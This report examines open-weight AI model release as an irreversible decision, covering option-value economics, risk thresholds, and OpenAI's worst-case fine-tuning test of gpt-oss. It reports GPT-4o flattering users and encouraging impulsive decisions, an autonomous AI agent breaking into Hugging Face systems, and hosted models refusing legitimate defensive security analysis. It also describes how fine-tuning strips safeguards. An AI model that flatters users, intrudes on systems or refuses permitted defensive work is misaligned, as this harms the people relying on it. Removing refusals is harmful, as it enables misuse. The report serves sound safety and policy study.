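# Publishing AI model weights as an irreversible decision: what must be checked before release

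## What a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires during training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published weights, and companies, universities and hobbyists build on them. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them, so many researchers, developers and official reports hold that the important checks must happen before publication. Most critics of that view accept that nobody can delete every copy, but they deny that release is the only point at which anyone can exercise control.

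The dispute has intensified as open-weight models have come closer to the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. It also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

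### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

A model's weights are a set of files. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of the two open-weight models the company released in August 2025, either of which would fit on a cheap external drive. The larger has about 117 billion parameters (roughly, another word for weights), takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller takes up about 14 gigabytes and can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

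Someone who has the files can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on additional data. A clinic might do this to get better medical notes, and someone else might use the same technique to stop the model from refusing to help with a weapon. Fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

A hosted model, by contrast, runs on servers that belong to its developer or a partner. The user sends a request and gets back an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes access through a single application, through an API (a programming interface that lets other software send requests), and through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model on the host's machines. None of these arrangements gives the customer a copy of the weights.

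Open-weight models are often called "open source", usually wrongly. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. The distinction hardly affects how much control a developer gives up, since a person needs neither the training code nor the training data to run or modify a model.

### What happens to each control

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a host can do after launch: monitor how people use the model, update its safety filters, revoke a user's access, or shut the model down. None of this is possible with a downloaded copy. Zhang draws on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which identifies five properties that distinguish open models. Three are broader access, greater customizability, and the ability to adapt and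 run the model locally. The other two are that developers cannot rescind access and cannot monitor or moderate use. Several of the paper's authors worked at organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so the list does not come from opponents of openness.

The first thing a developer gives up is monitoring. A developer that hosts its model sees the requests that come in and can spot patterns of abuse. After publication, people run the model on their own hardware, on rented cloud machines, or through companies that specialise in serving open models. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, the developer sees none of this use by default. The specialised companies know which models they serve, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them, but there is no one to arrange it with when people run the model on their own computers.

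A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer make users accept a fix. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can fix a flaw there for every user. Once the weights are public, the developer can release a better version, but companies that built products on the old one keep its flaws until they choose to update, and someone who downloaded it because of a flaw has no reason to update.

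Publishing a model's weights makes it close to impossible for the developer to refuse users. A company that hosts its model can ban an account or ask for proof of identity. A developer that publishes the weights can forbid certain uses in the licence, but mainly honest users will obey it. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, but the weights soon spread through peer-to-peer file sharing. The remaining barriers are practical, chiefly expertise and the cost of hardware.

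The developer also cannot fully retire the model. Together, the developer and the download sites can stop further downloads, but they cannot remove the copies people already have. Some researchers consider this an advantage because developers of hosted models regularly retire them, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a retired model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to keep its safeguards in place. Some hosts screen requests and answers with separate filters, which users who run the model themselves can leave out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to get rid of, but fine-tuning can often remove them, and researchers have not settled how far better methods can prevent this. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can also weaken a closed model's safety training where the host allows fine-tuning. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay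 by Thinking Machines, which publishes weights itself, treats hosted fine-tuning as a halfway stage because the provider can still watch usage, maintain guardrails and cut off a customer.

### What openness buys

People want open weights because of the same properties that take control away from the developer. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own premises without sending sensitive data to anyone else. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs, and researchers can study its inner workings, which some safety research requires. Open weights also let people outside a few firms decide how AI behaves, give useful tools to people who defend computer systems, and make it harder for a handful of suppliers to dominate the market. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, compares open weights to open-source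 software, which much of the internet now runs on. Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not, but Amodei's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Weights alone do not reveal what data went into a model, though, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that some research, such as tracing where a model's biases come from, needs the data too.

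### Selection after deployment

Developers learn a good deal about a model only once people use it. Developers and users then correct, withdraw, keep or build on the model depending on how it behaves, a process called deployment-based selection. This can happen very quickly for a hosted model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on Friday, April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's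 standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to the process it uses to decide whether to launch later models.

If OpenAI had published that version's weights on the Friday, it could have posted a corrected version on the Monday, and many users would have switched. But users who enjoyed the flattery could have kept the old version permanently, as could anyone with a use for a model that encourages impulsive decisions. OpenAI might also have learned of the problem later than it did, because developers of open models generally lack the usage records that hosts collect.

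In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code and models. The case is good evidence that deleting published weights doesn't remove the copies other people have made. It is much weaker evidence about harm, since Microsoft withdrew the model over the missing test and not because anyone had been hurt.

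The spread of a model's files, people's access to what the model can do, and the resulting harm are separate things. A developer that hosts its model can end access to it, which can shorten the time in which harm accumulates but does not undo harm already done. OpenAI's rollback, for example, ended access to the sycophantic version but could not undo whatever people had done on its advice that weekend. A developer that publishes the weights cannot reverse the spread of the files, and how much access and harm follow depends on who obtains them and what else is available to those people.

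A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer take the model out of circulation if it turns out to be bad. Users still select among public models by choosing which ones to download and build on, but some of them look for the opposite of what the developer considers good.

### The argument and its two conclusions

The case for putting the checks before release can be set out in four steps:

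1. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall their copies.
2. Corrections that the developer makes later do not bind those copies.
3. People who hold a copy can remove the safeguards inside it.
4. Therefore any filtering that the developer wants to rely on must come before publication.

The first two premises are about as secure as anything in this field. The third describes the current state of a technology and could become less true. The conclusion about timing would still hold, because a developer has to build even a perfectly durable safeguard into the weights before publishing them. But the decision to publish would be less consequential, because the developer would keep some control through the safeguards in the published weights.

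People inside and outside AI companies accept that a release cannot be undone. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, said "This one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds no way to roll back all existing copies.

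*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. It concludes that risk mitigation must concentrate on measures that either take effect before release or keep working once the weights are out. The document is by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. Their view is harder to discount than OpenAI's, which one might question because OpenAI earns most of its money from hosted models.

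The four steps directly support the weak conclusion that release is the last point at which the developer has full control, and it is hard to see how anyone could reject it. The strong conclusion, that release is the only reliable selection point for the developer or anybody else, needs two further claims, and both are open to challenge.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, others can still take some steps to limit the model's spread and misuse. When hosting platforms remove a model, they create a significant barrier for casual malicious users, though determined ones may find another copy, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Khawam (2026), in *How Export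 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still act at certain chokepoints after developers have lost control. Whether these measures help much is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the kind of misuse.

The other claim is that selection at release is reliable. The GPT-4o episode gives some reason for doubt, because that update passed its tests and failed in use within days. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Developers who host their models face this difficulty too, and they also hold models back. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra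 because it fell short on safety. But a host that misjudges a model at launch can correct it the following week. The developer of an open-weight model relies on the same imperfect tests and cannot recall the weights once they are published, so it has to decide how much more certainty to demand before release.

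## How irreversibility changes the release decision

A developer about to publish a model's weights has to decide how sure it must be that the model is safe. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on land that nobody could later restore. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached much the same answer. Someone who may learn more later should hold off on an irreversible step more often than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

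### The value of keeping a choice open

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of this decision. A landowner can permanently develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide next year. By then, the owner will have learned whether the land is worth more developed or preserved.

A conventional analyst would work out the average future value of the developed land, D, and of the preserved land, P, and pick the larger. An owner who waits can do better, because by then the actual values are known and the owner can take whichever is larger. If E stands for the average over everything that might happen, then

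E[max(D, P)] ≥ max(E[D], E[P]).

The gap between the two sides is the option value of waiting. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the new information could not change the decision. Even an owner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about average outcomes gains from it. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from another idea with a similar name.

The theory of business investment contains the same idea. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average, so under the usual textbook rule the firm should build. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises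 is worth $386 on average in today's money, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

Waiting is not always right, even in this example. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. And if a competitor is about to take the whole market, the firm may be unable to wait.

Fisher shows that the environmental model and the investment model, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in a 1994 book, are formally equivalent. The option to postpone has value only because the decision maker can learn by waiting and still act on what they learn. Under the rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), an irreversible investment is justified only when deferring it would lose more than the information from waiting is worth. Delay gains nothing if waiting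 cannot reduce the uncertainty, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the 1974 papers established the result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise linearly. Later authors doubted that it holds widely for choices of degree, such as how much to invest, but Narain and colleagues argue that it mostly does. Publishing weights is close to all-or-nothing, because others can spread the model from a single complete copy, so the 1974 result fits reasonably well.

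### Publishing, waiting and recalling

None of these economists was writing about model weights. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies the theory to AI companies, but to the commercial timing of their product updates. The example below applies it to a decision to release model weights, using made-up numbers in arbitrary units.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Publishing its weights brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 60 if it is dangerous. Waiting one period reduces the benefit by a fifth, to 8. Never publishing is worth zero.

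| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no recall | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 | 3 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0.9 × 8 | 7.2 |
| Release now, with recall after a loss of 6 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 | 8.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 | 1.2 |

Publishing now is the wrong choice if the developer can wait and find out whether the model is dangerous, because waiting is worth 4.2 more. This holds even though publishing now has a net benefit of 3 and so passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

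If the developer could recall the model, it should release at once and see what happens. The loss of 6 represents the harm people suffer before the recall, which can't be undone. Being unable to recall the model lowers the payoff by 5.4 (from 8.4 to 3) for a developer that has to publish now, but by only 1.2 (from 8.4 to 7.2) for one that can wait and learn.

The third row assumes that hosting, the main kind of release a developer can reverse, brings the full benefit of 10. This assumption favors hosting, because some people need a copy they can run privately or alter freely. Hosting is better than waiting and then publishing only if its benefit is at least 8.7.

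Much also depends on the 10% chance of danger. With these payoffs, a developer that puts that chance below about 3% should publish immediately, even if waiting would reveal whether the model is dangerous, because the information is worth less than the fifth of the benefit lost by waiting. People who agree about the theory may therefore still disagree about whether to publish because they estimate that chance differently. Similarly, the OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

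### What a delay has to buy

Delaying release is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it. If it learns nothing, it gives up a fifth of the benefit and runs the same risk, so waiting is worth 1.2, compared with 3 for publishing now.

Delaying release can give the developer useful information, even if that information is imperfect. Suppose the developer uses the delay to run tests that catch only some dangerous models and never reject a safe one. Waiting is then better than publishing now if the tests catch more than 30% of the dangerous models. The developer gets none of this benefit if it runs no new tests or isn't prepared to change its mind.

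A delay can also give defenders time to fix vulnerable software. If this cuts the loss from a dangerous model from 60 to less than 42, waiting is better even if the developer learns nothing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses a head start in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. The head start works only if they put protection in place before the weights become public and before capable attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. If defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and attackers take three months to get an equivalent model, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps. If defenders take about five months and attackers about a year, Commey's formula gives a success rate of roughly 70%.

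The decision is harder if people can discover a model's harms only by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans, finds that such learning generally favours faster adoption, because a regulator that delays use also delays the evidence. A summary of that work, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess before a product reaches the market.

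Gans also finds that the case for speed is stronger when society can reverse adoption, so it supports hosted access better than it supports publishing weights. A developer that has published the weights may learn as much from use as a host does, but it cannot apply what it learns to existing copies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about a technology's risks over time. A developer can try something similar by giving a limited group access first.

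### Two kinds of mistake

A developer can publish a dangerous model, which is a false acceptance, or hold back a safe one, which is a false rejection. In the example, a false acceptance causes a loss of 60 and a false rejection causes a loss of 10. If the developer must either publish now or never publish, it should publish only if it is at least 86% sure that the model is safe. If it could recall a dangerous model after a loss of 6, being 38% sure would be enough.

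Only the false rejection can be corrected afterwards, usually at the cost of the benefits of the intervening months.

Publishing the weights also removes later chances to catch a mistake. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a model has 100 dangerous flaws and a test before release catches 80, leaving 20. If the developer hosts the model, it makes two further checks during use, perhaps by monitoring requests and investigating complaints. Each catches half of the remaining flaws, so 10 are left after the first check and 5 after the second. If the developer publishes the weights and has no later checks, all 20 remain. To leave only 5, the test before release would have to catch 95 of the 100.

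Catching 95 percent of flaws instead of 80 percent cuts the number of missed flaws to a quarter. The sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, became clear only after launch.

The calculation rests on two assumptions, and both favour hosting. The first is that the checks are independent, so the second later check is just as good at finding flaws the first one missed. If the two later checks catch the same flaws, 10 escape instead of 5, and the single test has to catch only 90. The second assumption is that the host finds the flaw before anyone suffers serious harm. That is plausible for a model that flatters its users over many conversations, but much less so for one that helps somebody break into a hospital's computers in an afternoon. For harms that quick, a host also depends heavily on its checks before launch.

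A stricter test usually rejects more safe models as well. Suppose that a tenth of models are dangerous and that each dangerous model has one such flaw. With the payoffs used earlier, and ignoring the time spent testing, publishing is worth 7.8 after a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and 8.7 after one that catches 95%. The developer loses that gain if the stricter test also rejects a tenth of the safe models. It therefore makes sense for developers of open-weight models to demand stricter tests than hosts do, but only until the loss from rejecting more safe models equals the gain from catching more dangerous ones.

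### The case for lower thresholds

Companies deciding on a release more often use capability thresholds than expected-value calculations, which are rare. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or becomes too risky to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts these with risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI nearly that precisely, so the paper recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

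A company that does this may need different capability thresholds for hosted and open-weight models, even if it accepts the same risk from both. Tse and colleagues argue in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI that the threshold should be lower for open weights. They analyse the risk along four dimensions.

The first is the deployment environment, meaning where and under what constraints people use the model. A host sets those constraints for everyone, but once the weights are public, people may run the model in a hospital, in a bank or at home, with whatever oversight they choose. Tse and colleagues conclude that a dangerous ability is then more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops, so developers should set the triggers for concern more conservatively.

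The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. The framework describes four levels of actor, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Publication gives all of them access at once. A professional team can also strip out a model's safeguards and post the result, so that an ordinary user only has to download it. A developer that considers only what a typical user could do to the model will therefore underestimate the risk.

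Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For a hosted model, a developer can assess the system as it will run, with filters and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want the developer to assess the most capability a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. A model might refuse every request for help with a cyberattack but still have the relevant skills, which someone else could bring out.

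The framework weighs these three dimensions against societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Resilience includes the security of computer systems, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and the public's ability to recognise false information. A release crosses the threshold when the three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is too risky to publish this year could therefore be acceptable later if defences have improved. Open weights can help improve them by giving defenders tools to adapt and run, though Tse and colleagues add that defenders have to move faster than the threat.

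The argument is a good reason to set the threshold lower, but it doesn't settle how much lower. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement and offer no formula. They also acknowledge that the largest open-weight models are hard to run, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Commey notes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors. That barrier will shrink as hardware gets cheaper, while the files remain available.

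A developer could also mistakenly count the same risk twice. If it has already tested its model with the safeguards stripped out, the results include the effect of tampering, so it should not also lower the threshold for that reason. It still has reason to lower the threshold somewhat, because more people can reach a published model and nobody can monitor them all.

Resilience is also hard to apply because it varies from country to country, while published weights are available almost everywhere. A threshold that suits a country with well-defended hospitals and power companies may be too high for its neighbours.

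### The costs of withholding

Withholding model weights also causes harm, some of it permanent, although the strict side of this argument treats it as the safe choice. If a clinic goes without a useful tool for a year, the patients the tool could have helped cannot recover that time. If a few companies come to dominate the market while others wait for access, a later release may not restore competition.

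Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, finds that when both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects, irreversibility can favor either choice. The OECD gives the example of climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it cannot recover, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible.

The worked example already includes most of the benefits lost through delay, as the fifth of the benefit lost by waiting. Those benefits are gone for good, but the developer can still publish. The objection adds something new when waiting permanently closes off an opportunity or does damage that later publication cannot repair. In the example, publishing now would be better if the expected permanent loss were more than 4.2. If a rival releases a similar model first, that could also reduce both the risk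 the developer avoids by waiting and the benefit it gives up.

Commey makes the most detailed case that withholding weights can backfire. Withholding delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. A government agency or criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model, while the volunteers who maintain widely used software may have none of these options. In Commey's baseline, capable attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders need about 1.43, so withholding leaves the attackers with an advantage.

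Commey cautions that this does not mean the developer should publish. Unskilled attackers often have no substitute, so they gain almost the full capability from a release. Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of cases, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges of assumptions to illustrate the arguments and did not estimate them from data. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

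An analysis that counts irreversible losses only on the side of release will favour withholding weights too strongly. Commey's baseline includes a one-time loss for the irreversibility of publishing weights, but none for controlled access. Controlled systems can fail too, for instance if attackers compromise the provider or a government takes control of it. As Commey raises the assumed loss from such failures, the share of cases in which controlled access is the better option falls from 25.8% to 12.7%.

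An incident in July 2026 shows what defenders can lose. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and the company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, the commercial models the team tried first refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive material in-house.

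Commey warns against reading too much into the case, since nobody has run a matched comparison or measured how often hosted models refuse such work. The case shows that safeguards meant for attackers can hinder defenders at a bad moment, but not that the weights have to be public. Commey suggests that organisations running critical infrastructure could keep an approved model on their own systems, or that providers could offer emergency access to identified responders. Either would give defenders much of what they need without making the weights available to everyone else.

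*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for rigorously weighing harms and benefits before each release, because publication is permanent, and rejects any advance commitment to publish regardless of the risks. For models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, it calls releasing the weights irresponsible. The possible loss from such a model is so much larger than the 60 in the worked example that even a small chance of danger would outweigh the benefit of publishing.

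## Testing the model as others could modify it

Whether a developer's tests catch a dangerous model depends partly on which version of the model it tests. Developers of open-weight models have often tested only the version they publish, mainly by recording how often it refuses harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), points out that this approach is flawed because determined attackers can fine-tune the model before they use it.

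In effect, a developer that publishes weights releases every model that other people can make from them. Some people will train the refusals away and share the "uncensored" result, as they have done with many open-weight models. A more capable group might also train the model to be better at a dangerous subject, perhaps without meaning harm. For example, a company that improves a model's general knowledge of biology may also improve its ability to help with a pathogen.

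The versions are related like this:

ability of the published version ≤ ability of the best version the tester makes ≤ ability of the best version anyone could make.

Ordinary tests measure the published version of a model, but the possible harm depends on the most dangerous version anyone could make from it. Nobody can measure that version directly, so in a malicious fine-tuning test the developer acts as an attacker, makes the most dangerous version it can, and tests that one.

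Tests of the published version can be very misleading. On one of OpenAI's tests, which asks long questions about creating biological threats, the published gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, the same model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies report results both before and after they add safeguards. Ordinary users of an open-weight model will get the version with safeguards, but the results without them are a better guide to what an attacker can get.

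A developer does not have to test every possible derivative separately. When OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss into models that classify content, it added no biological or cybersecurity data, and it concluded that its worst-case study of gpt-oss covered these models too. That reasoning works for modifications milder than the ones in the study, but not for a derivative trained on a large new collection of biology data.

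### Automated tests, red-teaming and uplift trials

Zhang compares the three main ways developers gather evidence about misuse. One is automated testing, which puts a fixed set of questions or tasks to the model. A widely used example has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about problems that come up in a virology laboratory. Anyone can repeat such a test cheaply and run it on many versions of a model. But a good score shows only that the model has the knowledge, not that a person could use that knowledge to do something dangerous, which usually takes many rounds of trial and error.

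In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and look for weaknesses. They can follow up a promising answer and find problems that nobody thought to put in a fixed test. Anthropic's red-teamers concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could speed up an expert's research but could not produce truly new insights. Red-teaming results depend heavily on who the experts are, how long they have and what tools they can use.

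A human uplift trial measures what a model adds to people's abilities by comparing a group given access to AI with a group that has only ordinary resources. In a trial published in March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices who could only search the internet. Such trials come closer to showing whether a model could help someone cause harm, although answering questions about biology is still much easier than growing a virus. The results also depend on who takes part, how long the trial runs and which tasks the researchers choose.

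A developer could use any of these methods on a version of the model that it has deliberately made more dangerous. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss relied on automated tests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the study before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It imagined an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, good training systems, the ability to collect specialised data, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars. The attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI used its own most effective training methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

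In the study, OpenAI tested whether the modified model would approach the "High" level for biology or cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had rated below High. For biology, it tested a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone might get from the hosted model by tricking it.

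| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
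| Troubleshooting 52 protocols that are not online | Score of a strong expert among 12 with doctorates | Worse | Clearly better than its competitors |

The fine-tuned model was generally the most capable open-weight model in these tests, but it still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing and from being able to browse the web, so an attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget might get much of the same benefit. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not help.

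OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four more sets of questions. The sets covered dangerous pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few experts have. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These results put gpt-oss somewhat closer to o3 than OpenAI's own tests did. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it didn't include them.

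The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. OpenAI also built five small simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. All the models, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

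Removing refusals could not help here because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. Web browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools, or giving up on good ideas too soon, and had little to do with hacking. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve the results, but none added more than four percentage points.

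An attacker can also simply keep trying. OpenAI estimated the effect with the formula

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on a single try and α allows for the fact that repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. It would take about 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to afford that. Someone trying to break into a company unnoticed probably could not, because hundreds of failed attempts would attract attention.

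OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. The findings contributed to its decision to publish.

### How much the result supports

OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so their scores probably understate their worst-case abilities and make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Correcting this weakness would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that the added risk was small. However, the study provides little evidence of how dangerous the other models could become.

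Other weaknesses may have led OpenAI to underestimate what a better attacker could do with gpt-oss. The specialised training data was limited and included no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. The tools were basic, and other researchers had already improved results by having several AI agents divide up the work. An attacker could also have put back some of the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although the filtering seems to have had little effect on the model's biology scores.

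OpenAI did not run a worst-case test for self-improvement, the third risk in its framework, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. It ran ordinary benchmarks on the published version and on a version without refusals, and both fell clearly short of High. The company reasoned that a little more training on software and research tasks would not change much because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on them. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

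METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release under a non-disclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six recommendations urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

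OpenAI's main reassurance was that gpt-oss scored below o3, which was below the High threshold. According to METR, o3 was close to that threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. A model slightly weaker than o3 might therefore be only slightly below High. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell how much room for error there was.

### A comparison that aged within months

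The three open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison have since fallen behind. In July, Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compared the company's new model with Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but with none of the three that OpenAI had used eleven months earlier. By November that list was out of date too. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2 solved an average of 42 out of 69 difficult programming tasks, while its successor GLM 5.3 solved 52.5 and Kimi K3 almost 56. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Small 31 points on a combined index of AI abilities, 18 more than the Inkling-Small model released in July.

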